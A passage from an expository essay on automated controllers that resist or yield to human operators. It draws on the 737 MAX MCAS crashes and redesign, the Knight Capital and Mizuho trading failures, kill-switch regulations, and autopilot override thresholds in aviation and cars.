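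The NTSB went further in defending the existing procedures. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* quotes its view that the pilots could have recovered with appropriate crew management, even with the nose-down inputs. BEA concentrated on the time before MCAS first activated, when the crew did not carry out the procedures for a stall warning or unreliable airspeed. The captain also tried three times to engage the autopilot, although the stall procedure called for disconnecting it. BEA criticised the crew for not reducing thrust and for using electric trim only briefly. It says crews in simulator sessions found it instinctive to trim for as long as they needed to.

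The criticisms are a fair description of what happened. Less thrust would have made the aircraft much easier to control, and a long trim input before the crew used the cutout switches would have left the stabiliser in a better position. But BEA's comments also give reasons why this crew might not have managed either. The first officer had about 300 hours of flying experience and seemed overwhelmed from the first stall warning, and the effort of pulling on the column probably made it harder for both pilots to think. They were also in real danger, while pilots in a simulator know they are safe.

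The crew also had little preparation. After the Lion Air crash, regulators required airlines to pass on Boeing's instructions but did not require formal training, according to Aviation Week. BEA notes that Ethiopian Airlines distributed the instructions through a document system that couldn't show whether pilots had understood them.

### An override that didn't last

Both crews could override MCAS with the trim switches, but the override lasted only while a pilot held the switches and for about five seconds afterward.

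Pilots also had little information about what was going wrong. An alert for disagreement between the angle-of-attack sensors was supposed to be standard, but because of a software error it worked only for the roughly 20% of airlines that had bought an optional indicator. Boeing found the error in 2017, judged that it did not affect safety, and planned to correct it in 2020. Lion Air had not bought the indicator. The alert would at least have pointed the crew to the sensors, although its checklist gave them no action to take. Few pilots had heard of MCAS before the first crash.

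Even the stabiliser's movement was ambiguous. Another automatic function on the 737 routinely moves it during manual flight to help hold speed, so a trim wheel turning by itself did not necessarily mean trouble. MCAS also moved the stabiliser intermittently, and stopped whenever the pilot trimmed. The FAA later had the runaway-stabiliser checklist reworded to cover movement inappropriate for the flight conditions as well as continuous movement.

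The pilots had to fly the aircraft, talk to air traffic controllers and search for the right checklist while pulling against the stabiliser. The less they managed to trim, the harder they had to pull, and the less attention they had for working out what was wrong.

### The FAA's rule about time

The November 2018 order relied on crews to recognise the problem and complete a procedure in time. For the redesign, the FAA required that safety not depend on how quickly the crew carried out a special procedure if the stabiliser system failed in any foreseeable way.

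Under this rule, pilots may still have to respond to a failure, but the aircraft has to remain controllable with ordinary flying skills for however long they take to identify it. On flight 610, the first officer lost control within about a minute of taking over, so even a perfect checklist would have been useless if it took two minutes to find and complete. The original MCAS would fail this rule even if the NTSB was right that a well-managed crew could have saved flight 302.

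### The redesign

Boeing first changed the software to compare the two angle-of-attack sensors and turn MCAS off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time. Engineers chose 5.5 degrees to allow for normal differences between the sensors. The sensors disagreed by about 21 degrees on the Lion Air flight and by as much as 59 on the Ethiopian one, so this change alone would probably have prevented both sequences.

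Comparing two sensors doesn't show which one is wrong, so the software switches MCAS off when they disagree by too much. Losing MCAS only makes the control column lighter in situations that airliners rarely encounter, which is much safer than trusting the wrong sensor. For smaller disagreements, the software uses the middle value of the two readings and its own previous result, which reduces the effect of an oscillating signal.

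Boeing also removed the reset. MCAS can now activate only once each time the angle of attack rises above the threshold, and the angle has to fall well below it before MCAS can activate again. Using the trim switch only pauses MCAS. When the pilot lets go, MCAS can finish the original push, but the total for the event can't exceed 2.5 degrees. If the pilot has trimmed, MCAS later returns the stabiliser to the pilot's new position instead of the old one. This is much like the setpoint tracking that let the heater's operator keep the room at 18 °C.

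This second change would not have prevented the first push on the Ethiopian captain's flight, because a single full push from 4.6 units ends at exactly 2.1. But his two seconds of trimming would not have triggered another push, and he could have trimmed away the rest of the first one in stages.

The third change limits how far MCAS can move the stabiliser from its position at the first activation. If MCAS reaches the limit, the software disables it for the rest of the flight. Pulling the column still doesn't stop MCAS from pushing the nose down, because MCAS has to work while the pilot is pulling, but the limit guarantees that the pilot has enough elevator movement left to hold the aircraft level with the column alone. The FAA does not expect MCAS to reach the limit, given the other changes.

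Boeing had described these three changes by the time KNKT published its report in October 2019. The fourth guards against an extremely unlikely computer failure, found in a wider safety review, that could also move the stabiliser. Pilots would have had to counter it in time. Each flight control computer now calculates what the trim command should be and compares it with the other computer's output. If they disagree for a total of one second, the software blocks the faulty computer's trim commands, without pilots having to notice the failure first.

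The FAA also required a working sensor-disagreement alert, eight new or revised checklists, and special training, including a simulator session. Under the revised runaway-stabiliser checklist, pilots control airspeed with the thrust levers and use electric trim to reduce the force on the column. The checklist also includes a note that the manual wheel is easier to turn at lower speeds.

In the FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020), an independent panel found the redesign safe for a return to service. It accepted Boeing's analysis that pilots would not need exceptional strength to turn the manual trim wheel within the aircraft's certified limits. Flight 302 was above its maximum operating speed for much of its last few minutes, so this finding does not cover the conditions its crew faced. The panel also left open whether the checklist for inoperative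 stabiliser trim should include disconnecting the autothrottle.

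## Trading systems that could not be stopped in time

MCAS moved the stabiliser again each time the pilots corrected it, but the systems involved in two expensive failures of automated trading did not counteract their operators in this way. At the American broker Knight Capital in 2012, the software traded faster than staff could work out what was wrong. At Mizuho Securities in Tokyo in 2005, staff understood their mistake within two minutes, but the stock exchange's computer failed to carry out their cancellation.

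### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, a router called SMARS, received customers' orders, called parent orders, and filled them by sending one or more smaller child orders to the exchanges. The fullest public account of the router's failure is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets.

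The router once had a feature called Power Peg, which counted the shares it had traded for each parent order and stopped sending child orders when the parent order was full. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting function to an earlier point in the program and didn't retest Power Peg. Without the count, Power Peg would keep sending child orders after the parent order was full, like a heater that keeps running because its temperature sensor is stuck at a low reading.

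This did no harm until Knight prepared for a new programme for small investors at the New York Stock Exchange, due to start on 1 August 2012. Knight's engineers wrote new code for the router and reused an old flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, to switch it on. The same flag had once switched on Power Peg, which they meant to delete. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last one. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

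When the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and sent child orders without stopping. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders had been filled but didn't send that information to the router. Over 45 minutes, 212 parent orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 a second. Knight lost more than $460 million.

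From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

Soon after the opening, senior staff at Knight noticed a large position building up in an account that held, among other things, trades the system couldn't match to a customer's order. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit or raise an alarm, and its figures fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account collected positions from several sources, staff couldn't quickly tell where the large position was coming from.

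People had little chance of keeping up. By the end, Knight held about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, which had grown by nearly $150 million a minute on average. At that rate, the account would have passed its $2 million limit in about a second. Even an automatic block set at $200 million, a hundred times that limit, would have stopped the router within a minute and a half. Knight already had such automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, but not for the router.

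### Why removing the new code made things worse

While the orders continued, Knight's technology team tried to find and fix the problem on the live system. In one attempt, they uninstalled the new code from the seven servers that had it.

The release had changed both the code on the servers and the meaning of the flag on the orders. Uninstalling the new code was a sensible first response to a fault that appeared on the day of a release, but it reversed only the first change. Flagged orders kept arriving, and the flag now switched on the Power Peg code still present on those seven servers, so they began to behave like the eighth.

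The team could have made the rollback safe by also removing the flag from incoming orders, but that required knowing what the flag did on a server without the new code. Such repairs depend on understanding the system correctly, which people don't in the first minutes of an emergency. Disconnecting the router from the exchanges would have required much less knowledge, because it works whichever server is at fault. The SEC found that Knight had not given its technology staff the clear guidance they needed on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

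It is harder to say why nobody disconnected the router sooner. Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident*, an engineer's detailed reading of the SEC's order, argues against treating the order as a post-mortem. The SEC's task was to compare Knight's conduct with the rules, so its order lists what people failed to do and leaves out what they saw, what they were trying to achieve and what they got right. The objection seems fair. The order is poor evidence about the staff's decisions, though it is good evidence for the technical sequence. Staff who thought they had a small fault may have been reluctant to disconnect the router, because it alone carried at least 1% of trading in US-listed shares and disconnecting it would also have interrupted legitimate business.

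### A cancellation that failed in Tokyo

On 8 December 2005, an employee of Mizuho Securities meant to sell one share in J-Com, a newly listed company, for 610,000 yen, but entered an order to sell 610,000 shares for one yen each. J-Com had issued only 14,500 shares. The terminal warned that the price was outside the limit, and the employee pressed enter twice to dismiss the warning.

The events of the next ten minutes come from the Tokyo High Court's judgment of 2013, which Sumida, in *Haftung der Börse für eine fehlerhaft unterlassene Handelsunterbrechung im Falle eines Mistrade*, translates into German and discusses:

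| Time | Event | Shares sold so far |
|---|---|---|
| 9:27:56 | The mistaken order goes through | |
| 9:29:21 | Mizuho first tries to cancel | 1,822 |
| 9:31:29 | Sales exceed the number of shares in existence | 14,696 |
| 9:33:25 | Sales reach three times that number | 43,535 |
| 9:35:25 | Mizuho tells the exchange that it cannot cancel | |
| 9:35:43 | Mizuho starts buying against its own order | |
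| 9:37:17 | Mizuho finishes buying | |
| 9:37:25 | The exchange tells Mizuho that it will halt trading | |

The Tokyo Stock Exchange's *To All Investors and Concerned Parties* explains why the cancellation failed. The mistaken order set J-Com's first market price, 672,000 yen, and the exchange's rules then allowed trading only within 100,000 yen of that price. The system therefore treated the unsold part of the order as an offer at 572,000 yen, the bottom of the range. A software fault made cancellations fail on orders repriced this way while the system was matching them with buyers, which is when a seller would most urgently want to cancel. The exchange at first blamed Mizuho for leaving the revised price off its cancellation, and later apologised for the error.

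Mizuho's terminal displayed the order as already completed, which added to the confusion. The firm tried five more times to cancel the order and three times to change it.

Staff at the exchange had recognised the order as a probable mistake within about a minute. They telephoned Mizuho but expected the firm to withdraw the order itself. When one employee raised the possibility of halting trading, others doubted the need, because a halt would stop everyone else from trading. At 9:35 the exchange was still telling Mizuho that, in principle, members had to cancel their own mistaken orders.

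Without a working cancel command, Mizuho ended the episode by buying all the shares left in its own sell order. It still owed outside buyers far more shares than existed. Euromoney's *Japan* reports that the firm had to pay 912,000 yen a share to get out of this position. In total, it lost nearly 40 billion yen.

Mizuho sued the exchange for about 41.5 billion yen. The High Court held that the exchange had a duty to provide a system that could process cancellations and had breached that duty. But the exchange's contract with its members excluded liability except for intentional or grossly negligent breaches, and the court didn't consider the software fault gross negligence. The system had run for more than five years without this problem, and the two sides disagreed about whether anyone could have found the fault.

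The court found the exchange grossly negligent for failing to halt trading. It reasoned that by 9:33:30 staff could easily have seen that something extraordinary was happening, since nobody could deliver three times as many shares as existed. Allowing time to get approval and a minute to carry out the halt, the court concluded that they should have stopped trading by 9:35:00. It put 30% of the fault on Mizuho, for the typing error and for an order system with no limit on the number of shares and no second check after a warning. It awarded Mizuho about 10.7 billion yen. Japan's Supreme Court left the ruling in place in 2015, and Mizuho Securities' *The Conclusion of our lawsuit against Tokyo Stock Exchange, Inc* (2015) gives the final amount as about 12.8 billion yen with interest.

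Sumida thinks the judgment never properly justifies 9:35:00 as the deadline, and the exact minute does look arbitrary. The underlying reasoning is stronger, because the exchange could halt trading once it noticed that the sales had become impossible to settle, even if it didn't know why the cancellation had failed.

### A five-second pause in 2010

An automatic stop worked much better on 6 May 2010, during the flash crash. Traders were already nervous about economic news from Europe when a fund manager started selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The sale was worth more than $4 billion, according to *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets.

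The manager used a program that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. This rule assumes that heavy trading means plenty of willing buyers. In a panic, volume can rise because many traders are trying to sell, and the program then sells faster.

According to the CFTC and SEC's joint report, quoted in the research paper *The Flash Crash*, the program sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. as the price fell rapidly. By 2:45:28, buy orders in the E-mini market had dropped to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. At that moment, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's Stop Logic safeguard paused trading for five seconds.

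When very few buy orders are left, each sale uses up the best one remaining, so the next sale gets a lower price. A pause interrupts this and gives buyers time to come in. CME Group (2010), the exchange's owner, says participants used the five seconds to enter, change and cancel orders. Afterwards the price stabilised and began to recover. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the fund manager's program kept selling into the rising market until 2:51.

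CME Group has an interest in praising its own safeguard, and buyers might have returned at those prices anyway. But prices began to recover immediately after the pause, and regulators describe the same sequence of events as CME. Nobody had to identify the cause before trading could be paused, and the cause was still in dispute months later. CME argued that the fund manager had accounted for less than 5% of sales in the three and a half minutes before the market reached its lowest point.

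An advisory committee that reviewed the crash thought the five-second pause had worked well but warned that it could be too short if major news broke, as FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports. Outside US trading hours, CME now pauses S&P 500 futures for two minutes if the price moves more than 3.5% within an hour, according to CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

### Kill switches and the duty to have them

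A kill switch in trading is a way to withdraw a firm's orders from the market at once, stop the firm from sending new ones, or both. Knight needed to stop new orders. Its router kept sending them, so cancelling the unfilled ones would have achieved little unless somebody also cut its connection. Mizuho needed to withdraw the single order it had sent, which would have stayed in the exchange's computer even if the firm had been disconnected.

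American rules concentrate on blocking bad orders before they leave the firm. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, which applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange. These brokers must have controls reasonably designed to prevent erroneous orders and orders that would take the firm or a customer past preset financial limits. Firms must review the controls every year, and the chief executive must certify them.

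This rule already applied to Knight in August 2012, and the firm's compliance department had concluded that Knight satisfied it. In its assessment, the department mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. Knight paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule.

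FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, lists firms that still set unreasonable limits, leave some types of order out of their checks, or rely on an outside supplier's controls without understanding them. It recommends testing whether orders that cross a limit are actually blocked. It also recommends returning temporarily raised limits to their original values, and suggests that firms review any automation that does this. Such automation reverses an operator's change, much as a reconciliation loop does, but here the reversal is a safety feature.

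The European Union explicitly requires a kill switch. Under Article 12 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), a firm that trades by algorithm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every venue it is connected to. It must also be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. *Kill functionality* (2017), from the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, allows a firm with several trading systems to use a combination of switches and procedures instead of one physical button, as long as a single decision can withdraw all the orders.

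A companion regulation, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), covers almost exactly what happened to Mizuho. It requires trading venues to have their own kill switch and to use it when a member that cannot delete its orders for technical reasons asks for help. Stopping a firm's orders therefore no longer depends entirely on the firm's own cancel command getting through.

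ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) adds non-binding advice after a review prompted by a 2022 flash crash in the Nordic markets. Most firms in the review had automatic checks on outgoing orders, but some of the checks were not robust. ESMA suggests that a firm consider retesting an algorithm after changing its kill switch, just as it would after changing how the algorithm sets prices. A firm is legally responsible for an algorithm it uses even if another company supplied it, and ESMA says the firm must be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent or help.

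### What a stop leaves behind

The European duty covers only unexecuted orders, because a kill switch can't reverse a completed trade. When Knight finally stopped its router, the firm owned about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. In another 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it didn't own and would have to buy.

These positions would have roughly offset each other if the whole market had moved. A general fall of 1% would have cost Knight about $35 million on the shares it owned and made it about $31.5 million on the shares it owed. Knight was in greater danger because its own trading had distorted the prices. In 37 of the stocks, it accounted for more than half of trading while the price moved by over 10%. Buying pushes prices up and selling pushes them down, so Knight stood to lose on both sets of positions when prices returned to normal. If prices had moved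 back by 5% across all 154 stocks, it would have lost more than $330 million. The actual loss was about 7% of the combined positions.

A firm getting out of such positions moves prices against itself again if it trades quickly, but carries the risk for longer if it trades slowly. This problem is smaller the earlier the firm stops the faulty program, so the cost of stopping was no reason for Knight to wait.

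A program that is working properly can be harder to interrupt safely than a faulty one. The fund manager in May 2010 was selling futures as a hedge, to offset losses on a $75 billion portfolio if share prices fell. If somebody had switched the program off at 2:45, with 35,000 contracts sold, the hedge would have been missing the other 40,000, worth about $2.2 billion. The market then rose, so the manager would have gained by stopping, but nobody could have known that at 2:45. If prices had kept falling, the portfolio would have been less protected. Many trading strategies have the same weakness for shorter periods, because they buy one thing and sell another to balance it, and a stop can come between the two trades.

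Stopping also affects other people. Some firms continually offer to buy and sell, and everyone else relies on those offers to trade at a reasonable price. It may be prudent for one such firm to switch off during a panic, but if many do so together, the market loses its liquidity, leaving almost nobody to trade with. Finextra's *Flash in the pan?*, a summary of the joint report on 6 May, describes participants withdrawing and liquidity disappearing until some securities traded at absurd prices. Pausing the whole market avoids part of this problem, because nobody can trade at a bad price during the pause, but it also blocks people with good reasons to trade. The staff in Tokyo who hesitated over a halt had a legitimate concern, even if they gave it too much weight.

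For this reason, ESMA suggests that firms attach gradual procedures to a kill switch to limit the disorder it causes, and expects them to be able to withdraw all or any subset of their orders. A firm could then cancel a faulty algorithm's orders and leave its hedges in place. But the firm has to know which algorithm is at fault to choose the right subset, and Knight's staff were still looking for the fault while their router sent millions of orders. Until they found it, the safest option was to disconnect the whole router and deal with the positions afterwards.

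## What makes a controller yield, and when it should not

Knight could have stopped its router without knowing which server was at fault. Most of the other conflicts needed more than a quick stop, but in each of them a different design would probably have changed the outcome. The table sets out eight design properties, each with a case that it would have changed:

| Property | In practice | Case it would have changed |
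|---|---|---|
| Detect the override | The controller checks whether something is opposing its commands | A300-600, 1985: the autopilot trimmed against a crew who thought it was off |
| Yield in every mode | The same push disconnects the controller whatever it is doing | Nagoya, 1994: a push did not disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode |
| Stay yielded until told to resume | Letting go of a control does not restart the controller | Lion Air 610, 2018: MCAS could push again five seconds after the pilot released the trim switch |
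| Limit authority below the operator's | The operator can always counter the most the controller can do | Both 737 MAX crashes: repeated MCAS pushes moved the stabiliser further than the pilots could counter with the column |
| Hand over without a jolt | The actuators are in a sensible position when the controller lets go | Moscow, 1991: the autopilot disconnected with the stabiliser close to its limit |
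| Announce the conflict | A warning tells the operator that the controller is working against them | Nagoya, 1994: nothing warned the crew that the stabiliser was moving |
| Keep the off switch outside anything the controller or its parent manages | No other software can turn the controller back on | Reddit, 2016: Puppet restarted the autoscaler |
| Have a safe state to stop in | Stopping leaves the operator able to carry on | Ethiopian 302, 2019: the cutout switches stopped MCAS but left the aircraft out of trim, without electric trim |

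Some of these properties can partly replace others. For example, pulling the column still doesn't stop the redesigned MCAS, but the new limit on its authority makes this much less dangerous. Such a limit is especially useful because it works even when the controller fails to detect the operator. However, a controller with little authority also can't correct large disturbances. An autopilot that could barely move the stabiliser would be easy to overpower but unable to trim the aircraft for both fast and slow flight.

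Other properties are of little use alone. The autopilot at Moscow detected the crew's push, but too late to prevent the stall.

### The rule for airliners

The fullest written standard for these properties is an American regulation, 14 CFR 25.1329, which covers autopilots, automatic thrust and the displays that give pilots steering commands. The FAA rewrote it in 2006 for new airliner designs and some changes to existing ones. In its *Safety Recommendation* (1999), five years after the Nagoya crash, the NTSB had pointed out that neither the old regulation nor its guidance covered what should happen when a pilot moves the controls with the autopilot engaged.

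The current text of the eCFR's *Flight guidance system* requires quick disengagement controls for the autopilot on both pilots' control wheels and for automatic thrust on the thrust levers. Manufacturers must also assess what would happen if the pilot's command to disengage failed. When the autopilot disengages, each pilot must get a light and a sound distinct from all other cockpit warnings.

The regulation also limits how much the aircraft may lurch. A "transient" is any disturbance that neither the crew's inputs nor the weather explains. A minor transient might slightly increase the crew's workload or cause passengers some discomfort. A significant transient can cause non-fatal injuries, but the pilots must still be able to recover without exceptional skill, alertness or strength.

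| Event | Largest transient allowed |
|---|---|
| Engaging the system or changing its mode | Minor |
| Disengaging in normal conditions | Minor |
| Disengaging in rare conditions or after a failure | Significant |

The autopilot must not create a potential hazard when the crew applies an override force to the flight controls. A similar clause covers automatic thrust.

Manufacturers disagreed about whether to count an override as a normal event. The FAA explained its rule in the Federal Register's *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2006), which describes an objection from the French aircraft maker Dassault Aviation. Dassault supported reasonable protection against overrides but held that pilots were responsible for knowing their systems and following the proper procedures. The FAA replied that pilots had not always disconnected the autopilot first, and that some might have to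 move the controls immediately to avoid another aircraft.

Because an override is classified as a normal event, the rule allows only a minor transient when the autopilot disengages, whereas it would allow one violent enough to injure passengers if an override were classified as abnormal. The FAA had the better argument, since a protection that works only when pilots follow the procedure is missing in the cases that had caused accidents. But its evidence on benefits was modest. It calculated that the rule would be worth its cost if it prevented seven accidents in 34 years, and admitted that the changes might not have prevented the earlier accidents.

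### What the guidance adds

The regulation does not specify how hard a pilot has to push, but the FAA's Advisory Circular 25.1329-1C, *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), describes one acceptable way to comply. An autopilot with automatic disengagement should disconnect when a pilot applies enough force to suggest that they intend to overpower it, but not when someone gently bumps the column while getting into a seat. The circular gives 25 pounds (11 kg) as a suitable force for some aircraft when they are not on approach. It also allows higher forces for some approaches, landings and go-arounds, to prevent accidental disconnections close to the ground.

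This resembles the exception that proved dangerous on the A300, but it limits what the autopilot may do while the pilot pushes with less than the threshold force. The FAA says the automatic trim should not run against the pilot in a way that would make the aircraft move unacceptably once the autopilot disengages. An autopilot that never disengages in response to force has to meet a similar standard, even if the pilot suddenly lets go. An A300 designed to this guidance could have stayed in go-around mode at Nagoya without moving its stabiliser to the limit.

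The circular still permits one confusing feature of that aircraft. If a pilot presses the trim switch while the autopilot is engaged, the autopilot may either disengage or block the switch. Blocking it prevents a jolt, but the pilot learns little about why the switch isn't working.

The FAA's guidance also covers autopilots that disengage too suddenly. If ice builds up on one wing, or one fuel tank is fuller than the other, the autopilot may hold a steady correction that the pilots don't notice. When it reaches the limit of its authority and disengages, the aircraft rolls. The circular therefore recommends alerting the pilots well before this happens ("bark before bite"), so that their hands are already on the controls. The FAA prefers that the autopilot stay engaged while the aircraft is out of trim. *Improving Flightcrew Awareness During Autopilot Operation* (1999), an earlier FAA draft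 policy, similarly warned that automatic disengagement may not be the safest response in every case.

Even this standard has a gap, because its clause on overriding the flight controls applies to the autopilot, and MCAS operated only when the autopilot was off. A rule written for one kind of controller can easily fail to cover another that moves the same part of the aircraft.

### The force limit for cars

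Drivers must also be able to overpower a computer that is steering. UN Regulation 79 sets rules for steering equipment in many countries, and the Australian Government's *Australian Design Rule 90/01* reproduces a version of it. According to the introduction to that version, drivers can override any steering assistance at any time by deliberate action, for example to avoid an unexpected object in the road.

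Drivers should need no more than 50 newtons of force to override steering assistance, about the weight of a 5 kg bag of potatoes. UNECE, the UN commission that publishes the regulation, set this limit in its 2018 rules for emergency steering, which swerves to avoid a collision. OICA, the international carmakers' association, reports that every participant in a bench test found 50 newtons easy to handle and considered it suitable for the other kinds of steering assistance too. The limit appears to be unchanged. *Proposal for a Supplement 13 to the 03 series of amendments*, which WP.29, the UN's vehicle-rules forum, adopted in June 2025, concerns terminology and steering without a mechanical link.

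The car limit of 50 newtons, about 11 pounds, is the most force a driver should need to steer against the system. The FAA's 25 pounds is the force at which an airliner's autopilot should disconnect, and the FAA notes that moving the elevators against the autopilot may take a different force. A car's system could therefore meet its limit and still resume steering as soon as the driver relaxed. That is fine if the driver has just avoided a pothole, but if the system has mistaken a repair seam in the road for a lane marking, the driver would have to keep correcting it.

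### Eastern Air Lines 401, 29 December 1972

A controller that yields easily can also cause trouble. Eastern Air Lines flight 401, a Lockheed L-1011, was approaching Miami at night when the light that confirms the nose wheel is down did not come on. The crew abandoned the landing, climbed to 2,000 feet and engaged the autopilot while they investigated.

According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report, Eastern Air Lines, Inc* (1973), pushing or pulling the control column with enough force released the autopilot's altitude hold function but left the autopilot engaged. The autopilot then held the aircraft's attitude (the angle of its nose and wings) instead of its altitude, and the pilots could change the attitude with light pressure. The engagement lever stayed where it was, and the only signs of the change were that a light on the panel went out and "ALT" disappeared from two displays.

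Just under five minutes before the crash, the captain told the second officer to go below and check the nose wheel, and at about the same moment the aircraft began to descend slightly. The NTSB thought the captain might have leaned on the column while turning to speak, which would have released altitude hold. The crew corrected the first 100 feet of lost height, but later somebody reduced power. The autopilot would have raised the nose to compensate if altitude hold had been on, but in its new mode it allowed the aircraft to sink.

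A half-second chime sounded when the aircraft was 250 feet too low, and nobody mentioned it. The FAA's *Lockheed Model L-1011* explains that a flashing light should have accompanied the chime, but Eastern's aircraft suppressed the light below 2,500 feet. An air traffic controller saw an altitude reading of 900 feet but knew that such readings were sometimes wrong, and asked only how things were coming along. Seven seconds before impact, the first officer said, "We did something to the altitude." The aircraft crashed in the Everglades, killing 101 of the 176 people on board. The nose wheel had been down all along, and both bulbs in its indicator light had burned out.

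The accident is weaker evidence against controllers that yield easily than its reputation suggests. The NTSB never established that anyone had bumped the column, and it named the crew's failure to monitor their instruments as the probable cause. The accident does show how dangerous a quiet release can be, because the autopilot stopped doing the one job the crew were relying on it to do while the cockpit looked much as it had before.

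The two autopilot computers on this aircraft also had different thresholds, 15 pounds for one and 20 for the other. If the 15-pound system had been flying, a push of 17 pounds would have released altitude hold while the first officer's display still showed it as active. The NTSB believed that the crew were using the 20-pound system, so it didn't consider the mismatch critical. But the mismatch shows that a controller can yield when it should and still display the wrong state.

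### Choosing a threshold

The threshold can also be set too high. In June 1997, the captain of a Japan Airlines MD-11 descending towards Nagoya thought the aircraft was about to exceed its speed limit and pulled back on the column without disconnecting the autopilot. When his pull reached about 50 pounds (23 kg), the autopilot disconnected and the aircraft responded abruptly to all of that force. It pitched up and down violently, injuring 13 people, and a flight attendant later died of her injuries.

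The NTSB found that a similar upset had injured four people on an American Airlines MD-11 the year before. Boeing held that pilots should never move the controls with the autopilot engaged. The NTSB wanted Boeing to warn pilots against doing so and to change the design. It accepted that an autopilot that disconnects under force needs a threshold, so that incidental pressure doesn't keep disconnecting it.

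A controller with a low threshold sometimes yields to an accident, which is a false yield, while one with a high threshold sometimes opposes a deliberate correction, which is a false fight. Reducing the risk of one usually raises the risk of the other, so the best threshold depends on how often each happens and how harmful it is.

Suppose that over many flights, pilots accidentally lean on the column 1,000 times and deliberately push it 100 times. The numbers here are invented, but they have the shape a designer would expect:

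| Threshold | False yields | False fights |
|---|---|---|
| 15 lb | 100 | 2 |
| 25 lb | 10 | 10 |
| 50 lb | 0 | 60 |

If a false yield and a false fight are equally harmful, 25 pounds is the best of the three, with 20 harmful events. If a false fight is more than about 11 times as harmful as a false yield, 15 pounds is better, because preventing eight more false fights outweighs causing 90 more false yields.

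A designer can also reduce the harm from each kind of mistake. Suppose that a loud warning cuts the harm from a false yield to a twentieth, because crews nearly always notice and re-engage the autopilot. Suppose also that stopping the trim from running against the pilot cuts the harm from a false fight to a twentieth. Counting each unprotected mistake as one unit of harm gives:

| Threshold | No protection | Warning only | Trim protection only | Both |
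|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 lb | 102 | 7 | 100.1 | 5.1 |
| 25 lb | 20 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 1 |
| 50 lb | 60 | 60 | 3 | 3 |

The lowest threshold is best with only the warning, and the highest is best with only the trim protection. With both, 25 pounds is best again, but a bad choice of threshold does far less harm than before. The American rule and its guidance call for both protections. Eastern 401 had only faint signs of a release, and the A300 at Nagoya had no trim protection.

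The calculation leaves out the jolt on the MD-11. With a high threshold, the pilot can build up more force before the controller disengages, so even a successful override can injure people. A designer might filter out brief knocks by requiring a smaller force that lasts for a second or two, but a pilot avoiding another aircraft may not have that long.

The earlier MD-11 upset also involved a controller that yielded as its designers intended. As the aircraft approached its assigned altitude, the captain worried that it wouldn't level off and asked the first officer to slow the descent. The first officer turned a small wheel on the autopilot's panel seven times. Each adjustment cancelled the autopilot's level-off, which couldn't restart until the wheel had been still for two seconds, so the crew's corrections were preventing the level-off they wanted. American Airlines' training staff hadn't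 known about the delay. The captain then pulled on the column with the autopilot still engaged.

### Controllers that should resist

Some controllers exist to stop the operator from doing something dangerous. Flight envelope protection, for example, keeps an aircraft within the range of speeds and angles at which it can fly safely. On Airbus's computer-controlled airliners, a pilot who pulls the stick all the way back gets the highest safe angle of attack instead of a stall. In an emergency, this can help the pilot get as much lift as is safely available without judging where the limit is.

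A protection of this kind does nothing until the aircraft gets close to a limit, whereas an autopilot holding an altitude opposes any departure from that altitude. The pilot can fly as they like within the limits, so there is much less cause for conflict.

The FAA still restricts how these protections may behave. The same issue of the Federal Register contains special conditions for an aircraft with protection against high angles of attack. The pilot must always be able to reduce the angle with the normal controls, and the protection must not hinder an escape from windshear, a sudden change in the wind. Alpha floor, the automatic thrust that made matters worse at Nagoya, must not trigger during ordinary manoeuvres. In its 1999 draft, the FAA also asked for an alert whenever an autopilot's protection takes effect, so that pilots know why the aircraft isn't following the usual commands.

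Manufacturers disagree about whether a pilot should be able to exceed the limits of the flight envelope. Boeing's 777 makes the controls much heavier near those limits but yields if the pilot uses enough force. Airbus generally does not yield, however hard the pilot pulls, while its protections are working normally. Boeing's approach allows for emergencies that the designers didn't foresee, such as having to overstress the aircraft to avoid a mountain. Airbus's approach protects a pilot who is pulling hard out of panic or confusion.

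The case for resisting is strongest when the operator may be unable to act. Since 2014, the US Air Force has fitted F-16 fighters with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. In 2016 it saved a student pilot over Arizona who had passed out during a hard turn, which it could not have done if it had yielded to his control inputs.

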